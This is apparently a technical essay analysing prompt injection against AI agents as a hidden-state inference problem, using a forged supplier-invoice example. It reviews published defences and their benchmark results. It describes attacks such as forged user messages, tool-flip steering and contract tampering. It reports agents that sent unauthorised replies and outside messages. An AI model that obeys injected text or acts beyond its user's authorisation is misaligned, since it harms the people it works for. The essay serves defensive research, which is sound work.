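The plan was to use 200 pairs of histories per task and 32 samples per history. The actual test had no suitable pairs on Tiger and 24 on the attack graph, with five samples per history. The median was 0 for the engine and 0.043 for the written belief. With five samples, a single different answer produces 0.07, so the medians barely differ. The upper quartiles are more informative, at 0.23 for the engine and 0.69 for the written belief. In at least a quarter of the pairs, the agent with the written belief chose completely different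 actions on equivalent evidence.

The tester can **paraphrase an email** without changing its facts and check whether the agent's action changes. Here too, the likelihoods have to stay the same. If forged notices are more often urgent in tone than genuine ones, urgency is evidence, and a good agent should respond to a rewrite that removes it. Changing the layout or swapping in neutral synonyms is less likely to alter the evidence.

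The tester can ask the agent for a probability and compare it with the probability from Bayes' rule. If the payment agent answers 0.83 after the forged notice, it is treating the inbox as uncorrupted. The tester should also check that the answer fits the agent's action, because the written belief in the Tiger experiment did not.

An exact filter that uses the honest kernel would pass the first two tests and still treat the forged email as genuine. It would also pass the third if the tester used the same kernel, so the tester has to use a kernel that includes the attacker.

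## Estimating whether the context has been corrupted

Once the observation kernel includes the attacker and the hidden state records who controls each source, the agent can use the usual belief update to estimate whether an attack is under way.

### The attack as a hidden variable

The table extends the simple version of the invoice example with a variable for who controls the inbox. As before, ε = 0.1 and an attacker always writes that the account has changed.

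| Inbox | Supplier's account | Before the email | Probability of the email | After the email |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Changed | 0.045 | 0.95 | 0.283 |
| Honest | Not changed | 0.855 | 0.01 | 0.057 |
| Attacker | Changed | 0.005 | 1 | 0.033 |
| Attacker | Not changed | 0.095 | 1 | 0.628 |

One emailed notice raises the probability of an attacker from 0.1 to 0.66, because an attacker always sends this notice and an honest inbox contains one only 5.7% of the time. The two "changed" rows add up to the earlier belief of 0.32.

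The extra variable matters most for later decisions. Suppose the agent phones the supplier and learns that the account has not changed. Only the second and fourth rows remain possible, and the probability of an attacker rises to 0.92. If a notice from a different supplier then appears in the same inbox, and the attacker forges notices for all suppliers, the agent's belief that the second account has changed should rise only from 0.05 to 0.054. An agent with no record of the attack would start again at ε = 0.1, and its belief would rise to 0.32.

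The variable also stops the agent from counting the same evidence twice. Suppose two emails in one inbox report the change. Whoever controls the inbox controls both, so the probabilities of seeing the pair are:

changed: 0.9 × 0.95² + 0.1 = 0.912

not changed: 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 = 0.100

The ratio is 9.1, barely above the 8.8 for a single email, so the belief stays at 0.32, as it did when one attacker controlled both the inbox and the portal. Treating the emails as independently corrupted would wrongly give 0.80. A third email would not help either, since the correct belief would then be 0.31.

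### A trust agent with a written belief

A team at Fujitsu built a defence around this idea. Singh, Pahuja and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Intent is a Latent Variable*, describe MMA-RAGᵀ, a system for agents that answer questions using text and images retrieved from a store. A second language model, the trust agent, inspects material as it passes between the parts of the main agent. The POMDP describes the trust agent's problem, not the main agent's, and has six parts, (S, A, Ω, T, O, J):

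- S = S_env × S_adv combines the environment, meaning documents and tool outputs, with the hidden intent behind them, benign or malicious.
- A contains three actions. The trust agent can approve content, mitigate it by passing on a cleaned version, or refuse and end the task with a safe reply.
- Ω is the set of observations. Each is a piece of content with its type and details such as where it came from.
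- T is the transition rule, which absorbs everything the main agent does.
- O is the observation kernel, the Z of earlier tuples.
- J = J_util − λ × Σₜ J_viol(sₜ, aₜ) is the objective. J_util measures usefulness, J_viol is 1 when a safety violation occurs and 0 otherwise, and λ sets the price of a violation.

S_env contains documents but not the facts behind them, such as who owns a bank account. The model can therefore represent a malicious email but not an honest email that is wrong. A version for the payment agent would need to represent both kinds of email.

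An exact belief over all possible documents and attack strategies is out of reach, so the trust agent keeps a written note of its suspicions, Φ, and revises it at each check:

Φₜ = f(Φₜ₋₁, oₜ)

Here f is a single call to a language model, GPT-4o in the experiments. The prompt contains the current note and the new content, and the reply contains a risk score between 0 and 1, a decision and a revised note. Because the note has a fixed format, the total prompt length grows linearly with the number of checks. It would grow quadratically if each prompt repeated the full log. Like most written beliefs, the note involves no likelihoods.

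The checks happen at five points:

1. C1 screens the user's request.
2. C2 compares the action the main agent has planned with that request.
3. C3 screens retrieved documents.
4. C4 screens the output of each tool.
5. C5 checks the final answer.

The published procedure goes through these points once. A payment agent decides where to send the money after reading its inbox, so C2 would have to run again just before the payment.

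The trust agent also has to read the attacker's text, so an injected instruction can reach it. Singh and colleagues isolate the trust agent from the main agent's memory and give it its own prompt, but they acknowledge that an attacker who knew that prompt could optimise text against it.

### Memory and correlated checks

Two propositions support the design. The first says that memory cannot lower the best achievable result. If V(Π_Φ) is the value of the best policy that uses the note and the current observation, and V(Π_Ω) is the value of the best policy that uses only the current observation, then:

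V(Π_Φ) ≥ V(Π_Ω)

The inequality holds because a policy with a memory can always ignore the memory. It can be strict when two histories end in the same observation but support different beliefs about intent. For instance, a notice of a new account is more suspicious if three other suppliers sent similar notices that morning. But the proposition compares the best possible policies, so a language model that writes misleading notes could do worse with a memory than without one.

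The second proposition concerns the number of checkpoints. Let Dₜ be the event that checkpoint t detects an attack. Suppose that every checkpoint applies the same detector, without memory, and that the attack looks the same to the detector each time. Then every checkpoint gives the same result, and:

P(D₁ or D₂ or … or D_K) = P(D₁)

Five checks then catch exactly as much as one. The other half of the proposition is that a detector with memory can do better, because it can add weak evidence from early checkpoints to the evidence at a later one and so reach the threshold there.

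Even partial correlation between checks makes extra checks less useful. If a check catches half of all forged notices, five independent checks would catch 97% of them. Suppose instead that only 60% of forged notices contain any flaw the checks can detect, and that each check independently detects such a flaw five times out of six. A single check still catches half of the forgeries, but five catch only about 60%, and more checks would catch almost no others. False alarms can still accumulate. If each check independently flags 1% of genuine notices, five checks flag 4.9%.

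Even with memory, a later check is useful only if it brings new evidence. In the published procedure, C3 screens everything the agent has retrieved, and C4 then rescreens the tool outputs in that material. The trust agent's prompt includes an instruction to escalate its response when suspicious patterns recur. With an exact update, the estimate would not change after a second reading of the same text, just as it hardly changes after a second email from the same inbox. Escalating in such cases may catch more attacks, but it would probably also block more genuine messages that look odd.

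### How well the trust agent worked

Singh and colleagues tested the system on 43,774 attacks from ART-SafeBench, their own benchmark. The main agent in these tests used GPT-4o.

| Type of attack | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, with trust agent |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned text in retrieved documents | 76.5% | 15.7% |
| Text in images, extracted by software | 22.3% | 2.0% |
| Text in images, read directly by the model | 10.1% | 5.5% |
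| Harmful request from the user | 59.0% | 4.1% |
| Tool-flip (steering the agent to the wrong tool) | 82.1% | 63.5% |
| Attacks on reasoning over several turns | 48.5% | 8.9% |

The main result, a 6.5-fold fall in attack success, is the average of six separate factors, and the two largest, for harmful requests and extracted image text, account for much of that average. Tool-flip attacks are the largest group in the benchmark, and the defence barely affected them. With all the attacks pooled, the success rate fell from about 66% to 27%, a factor of about 2.4.

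Singh and colleagues attribute the weak result on tool-flip attacks to a "semantic resolution limit", meaning that a request designed to trigger the wrong tool can look just like a legitimate one, even to a reader who has seen the whole history. They recommend fixed controls on tools for such cases.

The trust agent had almost no effect on ordinary question answering. On 3,610 factual questions, the relevance of the retrieved text fell from 0.88 to 0.87 and the relevance of the answers stayed at 0.93. But few factual questions resemble an attack, so these results are weak evidence of how often the system would block a genuine notice of a new bank account. The trust agent also increased the average response time over 100 questions from 2.59 to 8.64 seconds, a factor of 3.34. That delay hardly matters when handling a supplier's invoice, but it would noticeably slow an agent that makes hundreds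 of tool calls.

### Problems with the ablation

Singh and colleagues removed memory and checkpoints one at a time to separate their effects, and measured how often the poisoned-text attacks succeeded. With no trust agent, 76.5% of the attacks succeeded.

| | Final answer checked only | All five checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Without memory | 56.7% (inferred) | 56.7% |
| With memory | 43.9% | 30.3% |

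Three of these four figures are measurements. Two comparisons support the design. Adding memory when all five checkpoints were in use reduced attack success by 26.4 percentage points, and adding the extra checkpoints when memory was in use reduced it by 13.6 points.

The fourth figure comes from the second proposition, which Singh and colleagues used to infer that a single check without memory would do exactly as well as five. They then claim that memory and checkpoints are "super-additive", meaning that the two together achieve more than the sum of their separate effects. This depends on the missing measurement. Call it x. Together, memory and the extra checkpoints reduce attack success by x − 30.3 points. Memory alone reduces it by x − 43.9, and the extra checkpoints alone by x − 56.7. The combined effect therefore exceeds the sum by:

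(x − 30.3) − (x − 43.9) − (x − 56.7) = 70.3 − x

At the inferred value of 56.7, the excess is 13.6 points. If the true value were above 70.3, the combination would achieve less than the sum. A lone final check would then have to be very weak, lowering the undefended rate by only about 6 points, but nobody ran the test that would rule this out. The experiment also fits the proposition's conditions poorly, because the checkpoints receive different text and instructions. Nor can it confirm that extra checks without memory are useless, because one of the two numbers compared came from the proposition.

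A second puzzle is that the full system let through 15.7% of the poisoned-text attacks in the main results but 30.3% in the ablation, apparently on the same benchmark. Singh and colleagues do not explain the difference. The ablation may have protected a weaker model, since the figure for GPT-4o-mini was 31.5%. However, the ablation's undefended rate was 76.5%, which matches GPT-4o, while GPT-4o-mini's was 78.4%. The ablation might have used a smaller sample and borrowed its baseline from the main results, but even then chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. One ablation run recorded 45 refusals, each of which ends a query, so it covered at least 45 attacks. If the true rate were 15.7%, a random sample of that size would show a rate as high as 30% only about 1% of the time.

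The setups therefore probably differ in some way. Until someone identifies the difference, the ablation is better evidence that memory helps than of how much it helps.

### Tools that turn harmful at the last step

The trust agent looks for signs of an attack in each piece of content. In *Trust No Tool*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) study what they call "cognitive poisoning", where there may be no such signs until the end. A compromised tool behaves normally while the agent tries it out, then does harm on one particular kind of final call.

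Their benchmark, TRUST-BENCH, has 1,970 episodes. In each one, the agent probes a tool three times and then proposes a final call. The tool has a hidden trigger that depends on the settings in that call. To set it off, the call typically has to request something consequential and leave out a safeguard, such as a review step. Each harmful episode has a matched safe version with the same task and outward interface, but with the safeguard restored.

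In POMDP terms, the tool's mode (honest or malicious) and its trigger are part of the hidden state. Both modes produce almost the same observations during the probes, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1, and good behaviour should barely change the belief that the tool is honest.

The defence, VISTA-Guard, therefore waits for the final call. It converts the probes into counts of warnings, mismatched identifiers and other anomalies, and adds a summary of the proposed settings. A language model trained on labelled episodes then assigns a risk score r:

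r = P(high risk) / (P(high risk) + P(low risk))

The guard rejects the call if r reaches a threshold chosen on the training data. Yan and colleagues evaluate it with a measure called GuardedJoint, which penalises both kinds of error:

G = max(0, 100 − 2 × attacks accepted − 1.5 × safe calls rejected)

Both rates are percentages. A guard scores 0 if it accepts everything or rejects everything. The table compares VISTA-Guard with a much simpler classifier that weights words by how often they occur.

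| Method | Test | Attacks accepted | Safe calls rejected | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VISTA-Guard | Same distribution as training | 4.2% | 5.0% | 84.2 |
| VISTA-Guard | Unseen kinds of tools | 2.4% | 25.5% | 56.9 |
| Word-based classifier | Same distribution as training | 9.1% | 17.7% | 55.2 |
| Word-based classifier | Unseen kinds of tools | 1.6% | 31.0% | 50.3 |

The fall from 84.2 to 56.9 comes entirely from errors on safe calls. On unfamiliar tools, the guard missed slightly fewer attacks but rejected a quarter of the safe calls. It also lost most of its advantage over the simple classifier.

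The size of the fall is uncertain. The score of 84.2 is an average over five splits of the data, with results from 60.8 to 100, and comes from the best of six underlying models. The other five scored between 39.0 and 67.6. The transfer results are reported without naming the model, so the right starting point for the comparison might be lower than 84.2. Yan and colleagues also acknowledge that the unfamiliar episodes were simpler than ones with a fully hidden trigger.

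Some of the guard's evidence would be easy to fake. One of its inputs is a summary score that starts at 0.20, rises by 0.55 for every probe that detects something suspicious, and falls by 0.30 for every warning from the tool and by 0.25 for every mismatched identifier. Warnings lower the score because honest tools in the training data sometimes had ordinary failures, such as dropped connections, while malicious ones tended to look too clean. An attacker who knew this could add a fake connection error. The model also receives the separate counts and may use them differently. In one worked example, Yan and colleagues credit the guard with catching an attack because of repeated warnings, even though warnings lower the summary score.

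### A limit on every detector

The tool-flip attacks and the clean probes raise the same difficulty. A detector can only use differences between what the agent observes during an attack and what it observes otherwise, so the size of those differences limits how well any detector can do.

Let P₀(o) be the probability of observation o in a benign case and P₁(o) its probability in an attack. A detector blocks with probability φ(o) after observing o. Its rate of false blocks is α and its rate of missed attacks is β:

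α = Σₒ P₀(o) × φ(o)

β = Σₒ P₁(o) × (1 − φ(o))

Adding them gives:

α + β = 1 − Σₒ φ(o) × (P₁(o) − P₀(o))

The detector makes the last sum as large as possible by always blocking when P₁(o) is greater than P₀(o) and never blocking otherwise. The sum then equals the total variation distance between the two distributions, TV = ½ × Σₒ |P₁(o) − P₀(o)|, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap. So for every detector:

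α + β ≥ 1 − TV

At a distance of 0.3, the false-positive and miss rates add up to at least 0.7, so a detector that blocks 5% of benign cases must miss at least 65% of attacks. If 100 of 1,000 notices are forged, this detector catches at most 35 forgeries and blocks 45 genuine notices, so most of what it blocks is genuine.

The bound can also be used to estimate the distance from a detector's error rates. On unfamiliar tools, VISTA-Guard's two error rates added up to 27.9%, so the distance between safe and harmful episodes in that test was at least 0.72. Those attacks therefore left plenty of evidence. An adaptive attacker would try to reduce the distance, so the bound for that case should use the smallest distance the attacker can achieve.

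The result depends heavily on which cases count as benign. In the invoice example, an honest inbox contains a notice of a new account 5.7% of the time, and a hijacked one always does. The distance between them is 0.943 because genuine notices are rare, but a detector that blocks every notice also blocks the genuine ones. The useful comparison is between forged and genuine notices, and a careful forger can bring that distance close to zero. A detector tested mainly on routine mail could therefore score very well and still be useless on the emails that affect payments.

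Processing an observation cannot increase the distance between the corrupted and uncorrupted cases. A summary, a risk score or a second reading of the same email contains no more evidence than the email. This is why correlated checks add so little, although a second reading may help a detector that missed something the first time. Memory helps because the full history can separate the two cases better than the latest observation alone.

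New observations can increase the distance. If one observation gives a distance of 0.3, two such independent observations give at most 1 − 0.7² = 0.51, and a detector that blocks 5% of benign cases must miss at least 44% of attacks. Yan and colleagues found a similar pattern when they varied the number of probes given to GPT-5.4, which had no special training. It accepted every call after one or two probes. After three, it blocked 56% of attacks and 29% of safe calls, so its miss and false-alarm rates added up to 73%. After six, the total was 38%.

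### When the observations are identical

In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) consider the extreme case, in which an attack looks exactly like a legitimate request. They argue that whether an action is appropriate depends on its context, and reject the common view that prompt injection consists of instructions hidden in data.

This idea comes from contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. Under this theory, whether a flow of information is appropriate depends on five things: the sender, the receiver, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the conditions under which it may pass. An attacker can lie about any of these, for example by claiming in an email that the department head has already approved a refund. An agent that believes every such claim will obey attackers, but rejecting them all would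 mean ignoring genuine approvals.

The formal theorem concerns an action a and two states of the world, w⁺ and w⁻. It makes three assumptions:

1. The action is appropriate in w⁺ and inappropriate in w⁻, according to a norm that the modeller supplies.
2. An attacker can produce the unverified information in w⁻ by changing only the inputs it controls, without contradicting anything the agent has verified.
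3. The agent observes exactly the same thing in both states. This covers its history, memory, tool outputs and the results of any checks.

If O(w) is the agent's observation in state w, and π(O(w), a) is the probability that it then takes the action, the theorem says:

π(O(w⁻), a) + [1 − π(O(w⁺), a)] = 1

The first term is the probability of carrying out the attack, and the second is the probability of blocking the legitimate request. Because the observations are identical, the agent is equally likely to act in both cases, so the two terms sum to 1. At least one error therefore has probability at least ½. This is the earlier bound with the distance set to zero.

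In w⁺, the supplier in the payment example has moved to a new account and sends a notice with the account number. In w⁻, the account belongs to an attacker, who sends the same notice. An agent that has only the notice cannot tell whether paying is right.

The theorem is correct, but it doesn't establish that such pairs exist or how common they are. A corollary extends the result to every verification method available to the agent, provided each leaves at least one such pair. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian state that this depends on what the agent can verify, what the attacker controls and which norm applies. They predict, but do not prove, that the ambiguity will become more common as agents gain autonomy.

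### The email experiments

In the first of several experiments, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian wrote 4,200 pairs of business emails that differed in a single clause. In one email of each pair, the clause was a claim that the recipient's email assistant already had permission to act, and in the other it was a neutral remark about an automated reply. Neither email contained the usual vocabulary of an injection.

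Two classifiers, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, scored 0.43 and 0.59 on AUROC when used to tell the versions apart. AUROC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random attack above a random harmless email, and 0.5 is chance. Both classifiers therefore miss attacks of this kind, but the emails may still be distinguishable, because the false claim is in plain text and a classifier trained to detect it might do much better.

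In the next test, an agent that could send replies received the emails. Some users had asked it only to read or summarise their mail, while others had authorised replies. SecAlign-70B is a version of Llama-3.3-70B trained to resist prompt injection.

| Model | User's request | Replies sent, neutral email | Replies sent, false claim of permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Read only | 49.8% | 54.0% |
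| SecAlign-70B | Read only | 85.1% | 88.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Reply | 97.3% | 97.7% |
| SecAlign-70B | Reply | 99.7% | 99.8% |

The false claim added only 4.2 points for Llama and 3.1 for SecAlign. Most of the unauthorised replies would have happened without it, because the agents gave too little weight to the user's request. SecAlign did much worse than the model it came from. Neither model sent anything in response to 4,300 conventional injections from an earlier public contest, but SecAlign warned the user about only 54.6% of them, compared with 89.8% for Llama.

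A stronger attack used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write emails against an assistant that ran on the same model. In 150 scenarios where the user had not authorised any reply, the attacker had three attempts and could revise its email up to 15 times in each. It succeeded in 96.7% of scenarios, compared with 0.67% for the original emails. Its emails usually included a forged earlier message from the user, which the assistant treated as the user's own instruction. The best emails also worked without changes on GPT-5.4 (63.3%), GPT-5.2 (89.3%) and Gemini 3 Pro (92.6%). A low success rate for a fixed set of emails is therefore a poor guide to what an adaptive attacker can achieve.

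The conditions gave the attacker an important advantage. It knew the assistant's standing instructions, which were to act directly and not ask the user whether to send. Asking would have been the simplest way to expose a forged message.

One variant restricted the attacker to persuasion, such as warnings about the harm of not replying. This attack rarely worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6 but succeeded in 79.0% of cases against GPT-5.2. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian treat this figure as tentative because the attacker often broke the restriction by inventing permissions.

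The last two experiments involved no deception. In the first of these, a user delegated a limited kind of task, and a colleague later asked for something outside it. The table shows how often the agents complied with the request in 300 scenarios, with and without a history of legitimate requests to learn from.

| Model | No history | With history |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29.9% | 7.0% |
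| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.2% | 24.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.2% | 24.5% |

The agents still carried out more than 90% of the legitimate requests in both conditions. In the payment agent's full tuple, the hidden state includes what the employee wants, and past requests are evidence of that. An attacker who can forge past requests can therefore mislead the agent about what the employee wants.

In the other experiment, a colleague's email asked the agent to do an authorised task and also to send an unauthorised message to someone outside the company. GPT-5.2 sent the outside message in 65% of 100 scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user said explicitly that outside messages needed approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two.

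These failures are serious, but few of them are examples of the theorem. In the first reply test, the user's request was in the context and settled the question. In the adaptive attack, the forged message came through the inbox, not from the user, and a provenance record would have shown that. The agents received different observations in the two cases but failed to use the difference. Better models or software could correct that failure.

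The theorem applies to the remaining cases, such as a perfect copy of a supplier's notice. Even then, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian point out that new verification can separate the two states, because the theorem no longer applies once the observations differ. They argue that attackers can invent unlimited contexts, while each method of verification covers only some of them. This is a strong objection to relying on verification in a general-purpose assistant. The payment agent has a narrower problem, because every forged notice has to name an account that does not belong to the supplier, and one call to the number in the company's own records can expose the forgery.

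## Limiting what corrupted context can change

No detector can catch a perfect forgery, so another approach is to accept that some false text will get through and restrict the actions it can affect.

To put this aim in the model's terms, split the history into a trusted part x, such as the employee's request and the company's own records, and an untrusted part u, such as emails and web pages. Call an action protected if taking it wrongly could do serious harm. For every protected action a, and any two untrusted parts u and u′, the policy should satisfy:

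π(a | x, u) = π(a | x, u′)

For the payment agent, this means that no email can change where the money goes. The best policy that meets this condition cannot have a higher expected return than the best policy overall, and the difference is the value of the true information that arrives by the same route as the false information. For example, if a supplier announces its new account only by email, an agent that meets the condition will keep paying the old one.

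Dongol (2026) points out in *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* that useful agents break this condition by design. For example, an agent paying an invoice has to use the amount written on it, even though an attacker may have written the invoice. Practical defences therefore let some untrusted text influence some actions, and they differ in which influence they allow.

### Keeping raw text out of the main context

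*AgentSys* proposes a main agent that never reads raw tool output. To use a tool, the main agent starts a worker agent with a separate context. The worker calls the tool, reads the result and can start further workers for subtasks. It then returns a few values in a fixed format, and an ordinary program checks the format before passing them on. The main agent doesn't see the worker's reasoning either. A validator also checks any commands that workers try to issue.

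One argument for isolation is that an injected instruction is more likely to succeed the longer it stays in an ordinary context. Without a defence, on tasks with four rounds of tool calls, instructions that arrived in the first round succeeded 60.53% of the time, compared with 15.38% for the second round, 5.88% for the third and zero for the fourth. *AgentSys* attributes this to the agent rereading the instruction at every later step. That is plausible, but the rounds probably involve different tasks, and on three-round tasks the first two rounds had similar rates (40.26% and 35.00%).

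The main test used AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday tasks such as banking and email in which some tool results contain injected instructions. Isolation alone reduced attack success to 2.19%, and the full system reduced it to 0.78%. On a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, 4.25% of attacks succeeded against the full system. The full system completed 64.36% of ordinary AgentDojo tasks, compared with 63.54% for an undefended agent, so isolation did not visibly reduce task completion there.

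The method assumes that the returned values are too narrow to carry an instruction. This is reasonable for a number or a yes-or-no answer, but a free-text field could let injected instructions through again. Narrow values can also be false. If the payment agent asks a worker for the supplier's current account, the worker can read the forged notice and return a false account number in the correct format. The main agent then makes the wrong payment even though its context contains no injected text.

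### Running the decision again

He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, leave the raw text in the context and test each decision instead:

1. The agent proposes a tool call.
2. The program edits the observations to remove anything that works as a command, while trying to keep the facts that the task needs. It produces several versions, from lightly to heavily edited.
3. The agent decides again using the edited text. The program keeps the earlier actions fixed, so that any difference comes from the edits and not from an earlier change of plan.
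4. The program compares the calls by meaning, since a language model may word the same call differently, and blocks the original if it does not survive.

If g(u) is the edited text, the test compares π(· | x, u) with π(· | x, g(u)). It therefore checks the condition above for only a few alternatives to u.

The assumption is that the user's request causes legitimate actions, while outside text supplies only evidence and details. An injected order has to cause an action itself, so the agent should no longer take that action when the program removes the order.

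No fixed attack succeeded against AttriGuard across four models and two benchmarks. Ordinary task completion fell by about 3%, and the agent used about twice as many tokens. CaMeL, an earlier design that plans before reading any outside content, also stopped every fixed attack, but it reduced task completion by about 20% and used about five times as many tokens. He and colleagues then gave an automated attacker full knowledge of each defence. The attacker succeeded 6.6% of the time against AttriGuard on Gemini 2.5, and between 29.5% and 82.0% of the time against the other defences in that test. They acknowledge that AttriGuard offers no proof of robustness.

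They also exclude cases in which the user hands the decision to untrusted text. If someone asks an agent to complete the to-do list in a shared file, anyone who can edit the file can add a task. Partial delegation remains in scope, as when a user asks the agent to email Alice if a web page is in English and Bob otherwise. An attacker who wants the agent to email Carol still has to inject something extra, which the test can detect, but an attacker who prefers Bob to Alice could just translate the page.

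The forged notice is close to that last case. The employee has asked the agent to pay the supplier, and the notice supplies only the account number. If the edit keeps the number, the payment to the attacker passes the test. If the edit removes it, payments based on genuine notices fail too.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSentry*, use reruns to repair the context instead of just blocking the call. After each tool result, their system varies the user's request and the tool's text separately and tracks the effect over several steps, in case the attack takes hold gradually. It then removes the suspect instructions and lets the agent continue. On AgentDojo, they observed no successful attacks, and agents under attack completed 76.10% of their tasks on average. The system raised false alarms in 2.06% to 5.15% of harmless cases. A forged account number would be difficult for this method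 too, because the repair aims to preserve evidence the task needs.

### Checking authority before an action runs

*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) places the check immediately before an action takes effect. The agent can read and propose anything, but a proposal runs only if it passes a gate that contains no language model.

A written policy classifies every field in every tool call. Protected fields include the choice of tool, the recipient and the record of whether someone has approved the action. Untrusted text may influence a protected field only through a "typed release", a narrow value that trusted code has validated for that one field. For instance, the path of the file to repair may come from an error log, but the choice of tool and the approval record may not. The agent can still quote the log in a comment, where the text has no authority.

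For each call, the gate checks three kinds of authority:

- **Fields.** Every protected field needs a trusted source or a typed release that authorises its value.
- **Effect.** If the tool will interpret a payload, such as a code patch, the policy has to authorise the exact change that the payload makes.
- **Invocation.** The agent needs permission to make this call now, including permission to repeat it.

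All three have to refer to the same action, so the agent cannot reuse permission for one action to carry out another. The gate also tracks what influenced a field, not just where its text was copied from. For example, a payment tool's name may come from a trusted list, but if an email led the agent to choose that tool, the email influenced the field.

In 400 coding episodes, Santos-Grueiro observed no unauthorised field, effect or call getting past the gate. The agents completed 231 tasks safely. Of the remaining episodes, 73 produced output that the system could not parse, 61 lacked authorisation for the effect, and 35 ran with authorisation but failed the task. The gate does not make the agent competent or the model's proposals safe. In one set of attack tests, models proposed unauthorised values in 196 of 300 cases.

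A format check is not enough to prevent unauthorised actions. In another comparison, a system that required only well-formed output let one run in all 192 test cases.

The method requires a correct policy, sound validators, a complete record of influence and no route around the gate. Writing the policy is a lot of work. An audit of 24 kinds of action, with 149 fields between them, initially found 18 problems, nine of them severe.

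For the payment agent, the recipient's account is a protected field, so its protection depends on the validator. A validator that checks only the format of the number would release the attacker's account. Requiring the number to appear in the company's verified records would stop the forgery, but it would also delay a genuine change until someone verified it.

### Hiding dangerous tools

In *Context-to-Execution Integrity*, the agent can propose a forbidden action. Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, remove the action from the agent's menu. Their method, risk-aware causal gating, gives each tool a contract that lists its preconditions, effects, cost and risk, along with any facts that have to be in the state to authorise its use. At each step, the program works as follows:

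1. It searches for the sequence of tools with the lowest score that leads from the current state to the user's goal.
2. It takes the first tool in that sequence.
3. If the tool is risky and the state lacks the necessary authorisation, the program hides it and offers the lowest-risk tool that could establish the authorisation, such as a confirmation step.
4. If no trusted tool can do so, the program asks for outside help.

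The score of a sequence is:

score = Σ cost + λ × Σ risk penalty

The risk penalty is 0 for a low-risk tool, 1 for medium and 4 for high. If each tool also carries a fixed penalty of 1, a safe route that uses five more tools than a route with one high-risk tool has the same score when λ = 5/4 = 1.25. With a larger λ, the safe route scores better.

Iyer and Babu ran 240 attack trials on each of seven models. An earlier version of the method, which considered only whether a tool was useful, allowed the dangerous call in 25% of trials. Risk-aware gating allowed none, and every model still completed the tasks that required a dangerous tool. The 25% was identical for all seven models because Iyer and Babu put a dangerous shortcut in 20 of the benchmark's 80 tasks, so it doesn't show how often such attacks would succeed elsewhere.

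The result depends on where the authorising facts come from. When Iyer and Babu let injected text set those facts, attack success returned to 25%. In their benchmark, reading an email can establish that the agent has confirmed the recipient, and even that it has approval to delete the message. They specify that these facts must come from verified metadata or an explicit action by the user. Someone would have to build that safeguard in a real system, and the gate would be only as reliable as the safeguard.

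Hiding tools helps most when the task does not need them. An agent that only summarises invoices should never have access to the payment tool. The payment agent does need it, so the gate eventually has to offer it, and Iyer and Babu acknowledge that their method does not prevent an agent from passing bad arguments to an authorised tool. Once the employee confirms that the supplier should be paid, the gate does not stop the agent from entering the forged account number.

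The gate also relies on the contracts being accurate. In a follow-up paper, *The Gate Is Only as Honest as Its Contracts*, Iyer and Babu (2026) study an attacker who alters a contract instead of trying to persuade the agent. When the task did not need a dangerous tool, relabelling that tool as low-risk had no effect by itself, because the search never selected it. Forging the tool's preconditions and effects as well made it look like the shortest route to the goal. This attack worked for all the main high-risk tools, and no value of λ prevented it. The payment agent's route already includes the payment tool, so removing that tool's authorisation requirement might be enough.

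Their defence, ContractGuard, adds three layers:

| Layer | What it does | Attack it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Signed provenance | Rejects contracts without a trusted signature | A trusted signer's contract claims too much |
| Typed attestation | Compares the contract with a trusted copy and restores any changed fields | A tool behaves differently from its contract |
| Runtime verification | Discards effects that the contract does not declare | None of the attacks in the model |

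With all three layers, attack success fell to zero, even against an attacker that tried every contract change the model allowed. Iyer and Babu assume that the trusted copy is correct and that the attacker cannot alter it. If that copy allowed a confirmation tool to accept confirmations by email, all three layers would preserve the mistake. The system therefore relies on the contracts, and on whoever approved the originals, instead of on the language model. This is still an improvement, because a person can review a list of contracts more easily than everything a model might do.

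### Paying for a check

None of these methods can establish whose account the email names. To find out, the agent has to take an extra step to get evidence from a source the attacker does not control.

This example uses a new set of invented costs for the payment agent. Paying a false new account costs 100, because the money is lost. Paying an outdated account costs 5, because the bank eventually returns the money. A check costs 0.5 and is as accurate as an honest email, so it reports a change with probability 0.95 if there was one and 0.01 if there was not. The attacker cannot influence the check, and its errors are independent of those in the email. If the check reports a change, it also supplies the account number, so the agent does not have to copy the number from the email.

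After one emailed notice with ε = 0.1, the agent's belief in a change is 0.32 (0.3156 before rounding). Without a check, paying the new account would lose at least 0.68 × 100 = 68 on average, while paying the old one would lose 0.3156 × 5 = 1.58, so the agent should pay the old account. The table shows what happens if it checks first.

| Check reports | Truth | Probability | Account the agent pays | Cost | Expected loss |
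|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed | Changed | 0.300 | New | 0 | 0 |
| Changed | Not changed | 0.007 | New | 100 | 0.68 |
| Not changed | Changed | 0.016 | Old | 5 | 0.08 |
| Not changed | Not changed | 0.678 | Old | 0 | 0 |

The losses add up to 0.76, and the cost of the check brings the total to 1.26. This is less than 1.58, so the agent should check. It would still be worth checking at any cost up to about 0.81.

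Repeating the calculation for other beliefs shows that checking is worthwhile between about 0.26 and 0.992. Below that range, a change is too unlikely to justify checking, and above it, the agent is confident enough to pay the new account immediately. An agent that wrongly counted two emails from a hijacked inbox as independent would reach 0.998 and pay without checking. The correct belief would still be 0.32, so its expected loss would be more than 65.

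The check also has to be much more secure than the inbox. Suppose that, with probability δ, an attacker controls the check and uses it to confirm a false account. An agent that trusts the check then has an expected loss of:

0.5 + (1 − δ) × 0.76 + δ × 100

This exceeds 1.58 when δ is above about 0.003. A check with a 1% chance of corruption would be worse than no check, even though the inbox has a 10% chance of corruption.

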